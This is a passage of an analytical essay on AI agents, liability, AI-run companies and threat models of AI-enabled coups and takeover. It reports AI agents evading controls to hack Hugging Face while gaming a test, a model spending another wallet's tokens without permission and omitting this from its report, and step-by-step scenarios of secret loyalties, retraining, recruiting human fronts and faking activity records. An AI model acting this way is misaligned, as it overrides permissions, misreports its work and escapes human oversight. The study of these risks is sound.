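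The enacted laws would prevent a Utah court, for example, from treating a chatbot as the owner of a wallet. They don't clearly stop Bayern's method, because the LLC is the legal person and the program doesn't need to be one. Ohio's bill goes further, because its ban on AI managers would apply to a company like Aineko if Manfred actually ran it. But as Bayern notes, states normally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed, so a founder could register elsewhere.

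Delaware's draft would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, which its supporters describe in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). An AI agent would manage the company's daily business, and the company could own property, make contracts and sue. Unlike Bayern's company, it would always have a member, either a person or another company, who must provide enough capital. The member would have to pay the AIC's debts only if they failed to provide that capital or used the company to commit fraud or break the law deliberately.

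A committee of officials and outside experts would decide which companies could take part in the trial. Each AIC would keep a log of its activities and tell the people it deals with that it is an authorised test. Officials could suspend an AIC or ask a court to dissolve it. According to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), individual tests would generally last up to 24 months, and the law would expire after 36 months unless legislators extended it.

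Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that agents will trade anyway, so it is better to give the people they harm a visible company to sue. Both have an interest in the plan. Nay runs Norm Ai, the firm leading Delaware's partnership with industry, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Company taxes and fees bring in about a third of the state's revenue, and Spotlight Delaware quotes her as saying that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit" to the state. LoPucki described this competition for fees.

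Critics concentrate on the protection for members, which state representative Frank Burns said would encourage people to use riskier models (Delaware Public Media, *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2026). In October 2026 James Comer, chair of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, demanded the state's documents on the plan. Christopher Bruner, a professor of business law, said the state had no overall plan for dealing with the harm such companies might do (WHYY, *‘Not putting brakes on’*). These objections are strongest if the capital requirement is low, because an injured customer would be relying mostly on the company's money.

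### Who pays when an agent causes a loss

In California, people and firms that developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously. This rule comes from Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. Defendants may still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly to blame. Plaintiffs still have to prove their case.

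An invented example shows how much that leaves open. Priya runs an agent that resells used catering equipment through her account on an online marketplace. She has told it to make as much money as it can and not to bother her. Colin, who enjoys her posts about the agent, has given it $5,000. On March 1 a customer complains that the agent sent him a false delivery notice. The marketplace forwards the complaint to Priya, who doesn't open it. On March 13 Grace, a baker, pays the agent $20,000 for an oven it doesn't have. The agent spends her money on stock it can't sell and tells her the oven is on its way.

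| | What they knew | What they could foresee | Whether they could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | The agent traded unsupervised, and a complaint was in her inbox | That it might mislead another customer | Yes, by pausing it or approving large sales herself |
| Colin | An AI agent was trading with his gift | That it might lose the money | Not after he had given it |
| The marketplace | One customer had complained | That the seller might mislead others | Yes, by suspending the account |
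| The server company | Priya rented a machine | Almost nothing | Yes, but it had no reason to |

Priya is in the weakest position. The agent sold the oven through her account, so Grace can probably demand a refund under the contract without showing that Priya was careless. Grace could also claim negligence, and the unopened complaint would support that claim. Fraud would be harder to prove, because it normally requires that a person knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. In California, Priya couldn't defend against any of these claims by arguing that the agent had acted on its own.

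Colin probably owes nothing. Assembly Bill 316 doesn't mention people who only give money, and he had no control over the agent. He could be liable if he had read the complaint and then sent another $5,000 to keep the agent trading, since courts can hold people liable for knowingly giving substantial help to a wrongdoer. If he had taken a share of the profits and helped run the business, a court might treat him as Priya's partner and hold him responsible for the whole $20,000.

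The marketplace had 12 days to act. Federal law protects online services from many claims over what their users post, so Grace's claim would be stronger if the marketplace had also handled her payment or guaranteed delivery. Suppose a court found the marketplace negligent and put 75% of the fault on Priya, 15% on the marketplace and 10% on Grace for paying without checking. If each defendant pays only its own share, Priya owes $15,000 and the marketplace $3,000. Some states would instead let Grace collect the full $18,000 from either defendant, which matters if Priya can't pay.

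The result could change if Priya had traded through an AIC that held $8,000. Grace could collect that $8,000 from the company, but to recover the other $12,000 she would have to show that the company's member had given it too little capital or had used the company for fraud or a deliberate violation of the law. If the company had no members, she could not pursue one for the rest. She might still sue Priya for setting up the agent carelessly, because a company shields its owners from its debts but not from liability for their own wrongdoing. Jenkins (2026) reports in *Alternative Entities* that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts the AIC would give owners the protection its drafters intend.

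### Identifying agents and their operators

Grace can't sue Priya unless she can find her. MJ Rathbun's operator came forward only when he chose to, and did so anonymously.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel et al., 2026) separates two problems of identity. "Thin" identification ties each AI action to a human who is responsible for it. "Thick" identification sorts AI systems into distinct, lasting units with stable goals, so that the law can influence the systems themselves. Thick identification is harder because an agent may run as 50 copies, change its own instructions and switch to a different model overnight.

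The "A-corp" is a proposed type of company that humans would own and AIs would run. Its registration would identify a human owner. The company would also hold the computing power that its AIs need, giving them a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. In theory, the company would then behave as one unit and try to avoid fines. Registering a human owner is practical. Relying on these incentives is harder, because they work only if agents have stable goals and care about what the company owns, which nobody has shown of current agents. The arrangement would also put more resources under the agents' direction.

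A simpler scheme would require every operator to register. That would help people like Grace, but it would also create a list of who uses agents and perhaps what they use them for. Someone whose agent is looking for a divorce lawyer, or collecting evidence against an employer, has good reason to stay off that list. Registration could also discourage a student who runs a free model at home, even though it would be almost no burden for a large company. An operator who intends to commit fraud with a downloaded model would not register.

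A better compromise could work like a car's number plate, which anyone can read, while the authorities keep the driver's name and release it only for a good reason. An agent could carry a similar number, and a court could order the release of its operator's name. The duty to register could begin when an agent takes other people's money, signs contracts or opens accounts, so a student whose agent only sorts her notes would never need to register. This rule would have covered Priya's agent before it sold anything, but not MJ Rathbun, which published an attack without handling any money. Extending the duty to everything an agent publishes would threaten anonymous speech.

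Any such scheme is only as reliable as the names in it. Bayern points out that a founder can give a false name for an LLC's member, and an agent can pay a real person to lend theirs. Dev, who forwards payments for $50 a week, might well agree to register as an operator for $50 more. A rule that made people like him answer for whatever an agent did under their names would discourage some of them from accepting. It would also let Grace sue Dev, though he may not have $20,000 to pay her.

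## Groups that ally with AI systems against their rivals

Some people might help an AI system because it could help them beat their rivals. A faction is an organised group in conflict with another group over power, such as one wing of a ruling party or managers fighting their company's board. A faction and an AI system are allies if each helps the other and each expects a share of what they gain. An AI system "expects" something in this sense if it helps when an offer serves its goals and not otherwise.

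Suppose two wings of a party are fighting over who will lead the country. One wing gives an AI system a data centre and logins to several ministries, and promises that nobody will retrain it. In return, the system plans the wing's campaign. The wing and the system are allies if the system would have stopped work without the promise.

The same events could have two other explanations. If the developer trained the system to follow the wing's orders, and it would have done the same work without getting anything in return, the wing is using it as a tool. Or the system may be steering the wing towards its own ends while the leaders believe they are in charge, in which case the leaders are a front.

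| Relationship | What the AI system gets | Who has effective control |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient tool | Only what it needs to run | The faction |
| Alliance | An agreed share of the gains | Both, while each needs the other |
| Human front | Whatever it was aiming at | The AI system |

None of the documented cases from Truth Terminal to MJ Rathbun involves a group allying with an AI system against rivals. Truth Terminal's promoters weren't fighting anyone for power, and they made no bargain with the chatbot. The worry about such alliances is based on scenarios, a historical comparison and some simple game theory.

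### How AI could replace a coup's supporters

A coup normally needs many people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who wrote the analysis, think advanced AI could let a very small group, or one person, do without most of these people. Davidson also discussed the analysis on the AXRP podcast, in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

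This could happen through singular loyalty, where the AI systems that replace an institution's staff all obey one leader. In one of Forethought's examples, a government under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots to replace its soldiers. The developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when they conflict. The robots therefore carry out some illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused.

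The head of a company could also order the AI systems that do its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation could do the same to its successor until a compromised system reached the army. Forethought points to "sleeper agents", experimental models that hide a goal until they can act on it. These experiments show that a model can hide a goal, but not that a secret loyalty would survive several generations of training.

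A few people might have exclusive access to AI systems that are better than any human expert at hacking, strategy or designing weapons. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so a group that hacked a small part of an automated army might have enough force for a coup.

In nearly all of these cases the AI is a tool, but it would weaken the position of the leader's human allies. After an ordinary coup, a general who helped can demand a ministry because the new ruler still needs his troops. Forethought argues that a ruler with loyal AI systems could replace even his closest allies, and that strikes would lose their force once AI did the work. A general who helped such a ruler take power would therefore be giving up his own bargaining power.

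People would still matter before a coup. Forethought's scenarios include engineers who push for ethical constraints and lose the argument, and judges who let a president automate the executive branch. A coup would have been much harder if the engineers had won or the judges had ruled against the president. Many of Forethought's recommendations apply to this earlier period. It recommends that developers audit models for secret loyalties, and that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

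Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all these risks depended on AI much more capable than the systems that existed then. Singular and secret loyalties also matter only once governments or armies rely on AI for important work. Models have improved a lot since April 2025, but no country has replaced its soldiers with robots.

### A company chief who takes power

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its AI 2027 scenarios, has described how the chief of a fictional company, OpenBrain, might become the effective ruler of the United States and much of the world:

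1. He fears that the government will push him aside. He has access to a version of the company's AI that never refuses a request and keeps no record of conversations.
2. He tells a few submissive employees that he is investigating insider threats, and they give him the permissions he lacks.
3. With monitoring switched off, copies of his AI retrain the company's systems to serve him while appearing to follow the official rules.
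4. The government sets up an oversight committee, but the AI is already loyal to him and passes the loyalty on to its successor.
5. The successor helps persuade the government to give OpenBrain its American rivals' computing power, and then spreads through the economy and the army.
6. A politician close to him wins the 2028 election, and he rules from behind the president.

The employees in the second step are deceived supporters, like Marta, who lent her bank account to an agent she thought was a designer. They supply the access that everything else depends on, believing they are protecting the company.

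The group's guesses of the probability that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator, if humanity avoids a takeover by AI itself, range from 2% to 20%. Someone who put the chance of an AI takeover at 40% would multiply these figures by 0.6, which gives 1.2% to 12% overall. The figures would be higher if they included small groups of plotters. The highest guess is ten times the lowest, even among people who work together, so the range mostly reflects their uncertainty.

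The scenario also assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, but that nobody can reliably check what goals a system has. It further assumes that one company is far ahead of the others and that its chief is hungry for power. The AI Futures Project acknowledges a tension between the first two assumptions, because developers who can't check a system's goals can hardly be sure they have set them. It also thinks developers may well fail to set them.

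Someone who secretly orders an AI to help him take power may be a front for it without knowing, if the AI isn't loyal to him. The AI Futures Project points out that an AI that loyally puts him in power looks basically the same from outside as one that exploits him and turns on him later. Forethought likewise warns that coup leaders might unwittingly use a system with its own goals, succeed for a while and then lose power to it. The AI Futures Project hopes this danger will deter people, and it probably would deter a cautious plotter, but someone who gives an AI such orders has probably already convinced himself that it will obey.

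A forum post, *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, describes something closer to a real alliance. An AI that escapes its developer has to hide, improve itself and gather resources, but these tasks conflict because a big training run or a growing fortune attracts attention. An AI that makes a pact with the owner of a large AI company can do all its training in the open. A commenter objected that companies already do large training runs without revealing any details. The poster agreed, but replied that the data centre's provider presumably knows the customer.

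The post is conjecture, but the difficulty it describes is real. Sami, the agent that earned $50 in 79 days, couldn't pay its own running costs. The owner of an AI company could easily have paid them for a thousand such agents, and could also supply the accounts and respectable name that an escaped system would lack.

### Cortés, Pizarro, Afonso and their allies

In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, argues that an AI would not need godlike technology to take over the world. He cites sixteenth-century conquests as evidence that a small newcomer can win by recruiting local allies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and captured Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, two years later. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually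 with about a thousand Europeans, had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513.

Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors succeeded because they had somewhat better technology and were more skilled at strategy and diplomacy. By analogy, in a war between people who have AI advisers and people who don't, the side with advisers might win, and the advisers might end up as the real rulers. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo calls military takeover "a diplomatic process" in which each victory brings allies for the next battle.

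Local people did most of the fighting. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors at the final assault on Tenochtitlan, so allies made up about 99% of his army. An article from the University of King's College puts the number of allies at 30,000 to 40,000, which would still be about 97% of the army.

The allies also supplied legitimacy. The city of Tetzcoco had helped found the Triple Alliance, which ruled the Aztec Empire. *The Native Conquistador* (Brian, Benton and García Loaeza, 2015) describes how the city's ruling family split. The ruler fled to Tenochtitlan, and Cortés replaced him with a half-brother, Tecocoltzin, who sent messengers urging neighbouring towns to accept Spanish authority.

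In Peru, the Cañari people offered to guide Spanish troops and fight beside them against their enemies in Quito, according to *Sometidos al Cuzco y aliados de España* (Bravo Guerreira, 2003). Such allies could suffer heavy losses. *Memoria de los indios*, a 1548 account by Guacrapaucar, a lord of the Mantaro Valley, lists 596 men and 119 women lost on one expedition with Pizarro, besides gifts of gold, silver and fine cloth.

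| Ally | What it supplied | What it hoped for | What it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tlaxcala, Mexico | Shelter after a defeat, and warriors | Freedom from the Aztec Empire and high status | Favoured treatment, but less than it believed the Spanish had promised |
| Huexotzinco, Mexico | Help in the war | Recognition and lower taxes | Less than Tlaxcala, by its own account |
| Cañari and Chachapoya people in Cuzco, Peru | Fighters, guards and messengers | The defeat of their Inca rulers | Exemption from tribute |
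| Guamán, a Chachapoya lord | Fighters, and the capture of an Inca rebel's envoy | Safety from the Incas | Lordship over all Chachapoya territory, with Inca estates |

The table shows more varied outcomes than Kokotajlo's summary of Mexico, which is that the Spanish betrayed their allies and broke their treaties. Guamán did very well. Tlaxcala's council used the alliance to lobby the Crown, and around 1552 it commissioned a long painted history of its services, according to *Tlaxcala Under Spanish Rule*. By the 1580s its leaders were complaining that the Spanish had broken their promise of noble privileges. The Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* describes Tlaxcalans reminding the Crown of their loyalty for centuries afterwards, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had nothing left to protect.

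Spanish control also tightened slowly. Southern Affairs' *Peru’s Indian Peoples and the Challenge of Spanish Conquest* (1982) reviews Steve Stern's history of Huamanga, a mining region. In the early years, Spaniards there relied on local lords to get labour and tribute from their communities, and gave some of the lords land in return. Between 1569 and 1581 the viceroy, Francisco de Toledo, reorganised the colony around royal officials who judged disputes and managed tribute and forced labour. The Spanish had needed the lords for decades, and the communities below the lords suffered much of the harm.

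Historians would also correct Kokotajlo's emphasis on the invaders' cunning. Brian and colleagues present many native groups as conquerors with their own reasons for fighting the Aztec Empire. Tlaxcala, for example, had been its enemy long before Cortés arrived. The Spanish weren't always shrewd, either. When the lord of Tarama in Peru offered 300 warriors, the conquistador Hernando de Soto suspected the lord's envoys, tortured them and sent them home mutilated. Bravo Guerreira notes that the lord is unlikely to have wanted an alliance after that.

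The allies' accounts are also biased, since many allies wrote to ask for rewards. Huexotzinco's council told the king in 1560 that its help had been more valuable than Tlaxcala's. A great-great-grandson of Prince Ixtlilxochitl of Tetzcoco wrote the history that makes the prince the hero of the conquest. Such sources are good evidence of what allies felt the Spanish owed them, but less reliable about who was responsible for the victory.

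The biggest objection to Kokotajlo's explanation concerns disease. Matthew Barnett argued in the comments on the essay that smallpox had wrecked the American empires, killing the Inca emperor and setting off a civil war before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replied that even an empire that had lost 90% of its strength would still have been far stronger than Pizarro's band. Barnett answered that a state that loses most of its people and leaders may stop functioning altogether. Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, first limited his conclusion to times of chaos, then withdrew that limit after reading three long histories.

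Afonso's victories give Kokotajlo's argument some support, because he won them with the help of local allies and without the help of disease. At Goa in 1510, for example, a privateer named Timoji brought about 2,000 men. But Afonso captured ports, which is much easier than ruling an empire. When someone at the talk asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and a dozen expeditions in the Americas had found little and starved. The three famous successes therefore can't show how often a small force wins.

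A human faction allied with an AI system would be safer in two ways than the Tlaxcalans were with Cortés. The people who run the system's servers can stop it, at least for now, whereas the Tlaxcalans had no such control over Cortés. Developers also train AI systems to be useful and obedient, while nobody in Mexico had any say in what the Spanish wanted.

But the Spaniards were always few and needed local lords, guards and messengers for generations. An AI system that could run a million copies of itself might need human allies for a much shorter time. The lords of Huamanga had about forty years before Toledo's reforms, and a faction allied with an AI system might get far less time.

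### A game between two rivals

A group that distrusts AI may still turn to it if its rival does. The table below illustrates this with invented payoffs. The row group's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Rival abstains | Rival enlists an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Group abstains | 5, 5 | 1, 8 |
| Group enlists an AI | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

These payoffs apply if every AI honors its agreement. Let *q* be the probability that an AI betrays the group that enlisted it. A betrayed group gets 0, and a group that abstains still gets the payoff shown in the table.

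If its rival abstains, a group expects 8 × (1 − *q*) from enlisting an AI and 5 from abstaining, so it does better by enlisting first only if *q* is below 0.375. If its rival has already enlisted one, the group expects 3 × (1 − *q*) from doing the same and 1 from abstaining, so it does better by following if *q* is below about 0.67.

Suppose each group thinks there is a 50% chance of betrayal. Neither wants to enlist AI first, because doing so is worth 4 and peace is worth 5. But once one group has enlisted AI, the other does better by following, which is worth 1.5, than by holding out, which is worth 1. Both groups then expect 1.5, less than a third of the value of peace.

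When *q* is between 0.375 and 0.67, a group's choice depends on the probability *p* it gives to its rival having enlisted an AI. Enlisting one itself is the better choice if (1 − *q*) × (8 − 5*p*) is greater than 5 − 4*p*.

| Probability of betrayal | Suspicion needed before enlisting pays |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 90% |

At the lowest of these risks, a rumour alone could be enough. Forethought advises AI projects to share information about their models' abilities and their use of computing power, which would make a false rumour easier to disprove. Two groups could also keep an agreement to abstain in this range, because neither gains by breaking it as long as each believes the other will comply, but below 0.375 both would be tempted to cheat.

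Real groups would have to guess *q*, and the group with the lowest guess is the most likely to enlist an AI first. If nine factions in a country put the risk at 0.5 and the tenth puts it at 0.2, the tenth has reason to enlist an AI. Its closest rival then has reason to follow, and a few leaders can't prevent this by staying cautious themselves.

The least realistic assumption is that a group that abstains is safe from its rival's AI. An AI that had overthrown its allies would have little reason to spare their enemies. Suppose instead that both groups would use copies of the same system, and that a betrayal leaves everybody with 0. Once one group has enlisted the system, the other expects 1 × (1 − *q*) from abstaining and 3 × (1 − *q*) from following. Following is then better whenever *q* is below 1, because abstaining no longer protects a group from betrayal.

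The game also leaves out everyone who belongs to neither group, though they could lose heavily whichever side won. The risk of betrayal is also fixed in the game, but a real faction could reduce it by giving the AI less access, although it would then get less help.

### Why an AI system would side with people

A system that can bargain with a faction could presumably also bargain with other AI systems, and it wouldn't obviously choose people. At present people have much more to offer, because they own the data centres and can open bank accounts, sign leases and hold public office. A faction can also put some of its promises into contracts that a human trustee or a company could enforce.

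AI systems plotting together would have no court to enforce their agreements. Each would know that the others were willing to deceive and break the law to get power, so it would have little reason to trust them. Successful revolutionaries have often turned on one another for similar reasons. Any of the AI systems could also gain by exposing the plot to people in return for a reward.

This advantage would shrink if AI systems kept getting more capable. A faction that was a valuable partner might become a burden within a few years, once AI systems could do its work better. People might also become unable to judge the evidence when one AI accused another of plotting. Copies of a single model might have the same goals, in which case they could cooperate without making a deal.

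Whether a faction can recruit an AI system therefore depends largely on what the system wants. A system whose wants take few resources to satisfy, like those in Redwood Research's proposal, might settle for money and a guarantee against deletion. A few rich people could provide the money, but they could hardly guarantee that no later government would delete the system. A system that wanted as many resources as possible would be harder to recruit. It would compare the faction's offer with what it could get by winning alongside other AI systems, and few factions would credibly promise it half of a country.

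### Whether either side could trust the other

Each side in such an alliance has to keep its promises only after it has received the other's help. A party wing that has won power with an AI system's help could immediately retrain the system, and an AI system that has gained control of the army no longer needs the party wing. Both sides can foresee this, so each has reason to hold something back or to strike first.

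The usual remedy is to trade in small steps. If the wing provides a week of computing for each week of campaign work, neither side can lose more than a week's worth of computing or work by trusting the other. That could work for an election campaign, but it fails for a coup, because at some point one side gets decisive control all at once and then has little to fear from losing the other's cooperation.

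A faction might instead keep a switch that shuts the AI down. The switch protects the faction while it works, but an AI that runs the faction's security could probably disable it. The switch also gives the AI a reason to distrust any promise by the faction not to delete it.

Training an AI to keep its word would seem to solve half of the problem only if the training worked, and a faction whose training worked completely would have a tool and wouldn't need a bargain. If the training failed, the AI might behave as promised only until it no longer had to. The faction would then be in the same position as OpenBrain's chief, who can't inspect the goals of the AI he relies on.

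Cortés's allies in Tlaxcala and Huexotzinco could take their complaints to the Spanish king, who had authority over the conquistadors and his own reasons to keep them in check. Stern's history describes villagers in Huamanga using Spanish courts to get their tribute reduced. A faction that helped an AI system overthrow the government would lack this protection, because it would have removed the authority best able to hold the system to its promise. Any court that survived would be unlikely to enforce a bargain to seize power.

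## The argument that human support could let AI systems dominate

Few people could stage a coup, even with an AI's help. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described how AI systems might gain power with more ordinary human help, such as rented servers and a signed lease, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if they set out to, and that human allies could help by giving them somewhere to run where nobody would switch them off.

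### An "AI headquarters" in human names

Karnofsky begins with how many copies of an AI system could run at once. Training a system takes far more computing than running it. He assumes that a system able to do any job a person can do from a computer would take 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, so whoever trained the system could run about 300 million copies for a year. That number equals about 6% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more machines.

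People could still turn off the servers. So the systems would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and factories. He suggests they might get one like this:

1. They recruit people by deceiving them, threatening them, or promising to treat them well once AI systems are in charge.
2. They give these allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money.
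3. The allies rent servers and buy property in their own names.
4. The systems run there, earn more and expand, while the authorities see only property that belongs to people.
5. The headquarters becomes strong enough that governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

The AI systems would effectively control the headquarters, with the allies only nominally in charge. Karnofsky thinks this could happen even if people deliberately ran very few AI systems. A single system that escaped and found a few allies could pay for more and more copies of itself, and to outsiders the operation might look like people renting servers for a trading firm.

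He suggests that, besides gaining human allies, AI systems could fake their activity records and use a company's own servers as their headquarters, or rent servers by posing as a customer. He assumes from the start that, "for some weird reason", the systems want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it, and the essay considers what might follow.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI system might resist people to protect itself. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a drive for self-protection could emerge without anyone intending it. Some people might also build in this drive on purpose, because they want a more human-like companion or would be happy to see AI replace humanity.

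They also explain that until robots are as dexterous and common as humans, such a system would depend on people to act in the physical world and on human industry for electricity and hardware. It could get their help by paying them, persuading them or influencing their leaders.

Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. Agents need things that people hold.
2. Enough people will supply them.
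3. Support feeds on itself.
4. People can't withdraw their support in time.
5. Several supported systems together outweigh human control.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. Someone who thought each premise 90% likely, given the ones before it, should think it 59% likely that all five are true. At 70% each, the figure falls to 17%. These figures cover only one route to AI dominance, and a person could reject that route while worrying a great deal about others.

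### Whether agents need things that people hold

In 2026 several agents took things that nobody had given them. The most serious case was in July, when OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

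The agents seem to have been trying to pass their test. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks they discussed with each other were among the hardest 22%. According to OpenAI, many agents already had the answer but misunderstood how the test was scored, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their results.

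In a smaller case on June 26, an OpenAI research model was updating a prototype for trading cryptocurrency and needed to pay a fee on a test network, where programmers try out software with tokens that have no value elsewhere. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* reports that OpenAI had given the model no funded wallet and no permission to spend from any wallet it found. The model spent someone else's tokens anyway and didn't mention this when it reported the job done.

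According to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026), the model's reasoning shows it considered whether it had permission and decided that using the tokens was acceptable, partly because they were worthless. OpenAI concluded that a model can substitute its own judgement about likely harm for the account holder's permission. A model that reasons this way about worthless tokens might do the same with small amounts of real money.

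Engadget also lists Australia's Medicare portal and several US federal agencies among the targets of AI agents. If agents can take what they need, human supporters matter less than Karnofsky's headquarters example suggests. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes an extreme version of this from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could be "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked computers, so the agents running it would not need a human supporter to pay for computers.

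The incidents fall well short of that. The agents in the July breach still depended on OpenAI, which supplied their computers and had relaxed its usual safeguards for the test. OpenAI stopped the test runs once it noticed what was happening and quarantined the main model involved. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes full escape from breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of a restricted environment. The last two have both happened, but he says full escape remains hypothetical, though it may be near.

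Agents are also more likely to lose stolen resources than donated ones. The owner of a hacked server has good reason to look for the intruder, while an owner who rents a server to a supporter gets paid each month and has no reason to look. In July the agents got into accounts with other people's credentials, which their owners could cancel, whereas Ilse would keep renewing hers.

The premise that AI systems need human help holds for electricity, hardware, physical work and legitimacy. It is already doubtful for accounts and may soon be doubtful for computing. If AI systems no longer needed any human help, the argument about supporters would fail, but the situation would be worse.

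### Whether enough people will supply them

Some people might want to direct an AI system to undermine human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from over 100 experts, lists malice and a belief that people should have less control over AI among the possible motives. As users form stronger attachments to AI systems, some may also want to remove restrictions on these systems for ethical reasons. The report finds "significant uncertainty" about how common these motives are and whether people who have them could direct future AI systems in this way.

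Its figures on attachment allow a rough upper estimate of how many people are attached to AI systems. OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment in about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users. If the same share applied to everyone who uses leading AI systems each week, which is at least 700 million people, about a million would be attached.

Very few of that million would do much for an AI system. Wu's study of the GPT-4o protests found only 6,270 accounts, and posting a complaint is far easier than secretly renting a server. Many of those users also wanted OpenAI to keep running the model, which is nearly the opposite of wanting it to escape.

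Asking people to join a plan against humanity is also risky, as Bengio and colleagues point out, because anyone who refuses may reveal the plan. Suppose an AI system approaches people openly, one in 20 agrees to help, and one in 50 reports it. To get five allies, it would have to ask about 100 people. The chance that none of them reports it is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

A more careful system could avoid most of this risk. Bengio and colleagues suggest it might build trust for a long time before asking for anything, or nudge someone already choosing between two options towards the one that suits its plan. People who don't know about the plan can't report it. Even open appeals may not alarm anyone. When the iLands agents asked strangers for money to keep running, people mainly responded with amusement and a few small payments.

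The number of people needed also depends on what they can supply. An agent that needs 500 email accounts needs many helpers, but they can be anyone. In a government or company with a strict hierarchy, influencing the person at the top may be enough, because everyone else follows orders. Bengio and colleagues imagine an AI system persuading a dictator to further its goals in exchange for new technology. But a dictator is much harder to reach than someone looking for odd jobs, and usually has guards, advisers and his own plans.

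People connect their email to AI agents to save time, and many stop approving each action. There is plenty of evidence that people will give this kind of ordinary help, but almost none that many would knowingly help a system working against human interests. Without such people, the premise holds only if an AI system uses ordinary help against human interests and the people who gave that help do not notice or do not object.

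### Whether support feeds on itself

Support could grow by itself if each supporter brought in others. Let *S*(*t*) be the number of supporters in month *t*. Let *r* be the recruitment rate, meaning the number of new supporters each month as a share of existing ones, and let *d* be the departure rate, meaning the share who leave. Then

*S*(*t* + 1) = *S*(*t*) × (1 + *r* − *d*)

If *r* is 8% and *d* is 5%, support grows by 3% a month and doubles in about 23 months. If the rates are swapped, support shrinks by 3% a month and halves in about the same time. Because of this small difference in rates, 1,000 supporters would become about 19,200 after 100 months in the first case and about 48 in the second.

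Supporters sometimes recruit others. People who own an agent's token have a financial reason to promote it, and Shevlin's post about the agent Pip brought in two paying customers. An agent that receives more money can also spend more on finding supporters, which would raise *r* as *S* grew.

But neither rate is likely to stay constant for 100 months. GOAT's rising price attracted buyers in 2024, and its later fall gave them a reason to leave, so the same financial motive increased first recruitment and then departures. Hired supporters, by contrast, don't bring in others for free, and they stop when the pay stops. An agent that pays people $50 a week each needs $500 a week for ten people and $1,000 for twenty.

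The formula also has no upper limit, though an agent can't have more supporters than there are people willing to help it. Multiplying *r* by the share of willing people who aren't supporters yet adds a limit. With 10,000 willing people and the favourable rates, support then levels off at 3,750. At that point 62.5% of the willing people aren't supporters yet, so *r* falls from 8% to 5%, which is just enough to replace the supporters who leave.

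Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses a related formula for how one person comes to rely on an AI adviser. A driver who asks an assistant for directions finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later, the driver follows every turn and couldn't find the way alone. If *ε* is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, then

*ε*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*) × *ε*(*t*) + *η* × (1 − *ε*(*t*))

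Here *η* is how strongly the AI's messages build reliance, and *δ* is how quickly reliance fades when the messages stop. Reliance grows more slowly as *ε* approaches 1 because there is less behaviour left to influence. If *η* and *δ* are constant, reliance settles at *η* / (*η* + *δ*).

Oberman's model is purely theoretical and doesn't describe numbers of supporters, but the same formula could describe an agent that recruits people itself by writing to everyone who might be willing to help, instead of waiting for supporters to spread the word. The table compares the possibilities after 100 months, starting from 1,000 supporters.

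| How support grows | Recruitment 8%, departure 5% | Recruitment 5%, departure 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters recruit others, without limit | 19,200 | 48 |
| Supporters recruit others among 10,000 willing people | 3,300 | 41 |
| The agent itself recruits among 10,000 willing people | 6,150 | 3,850 |

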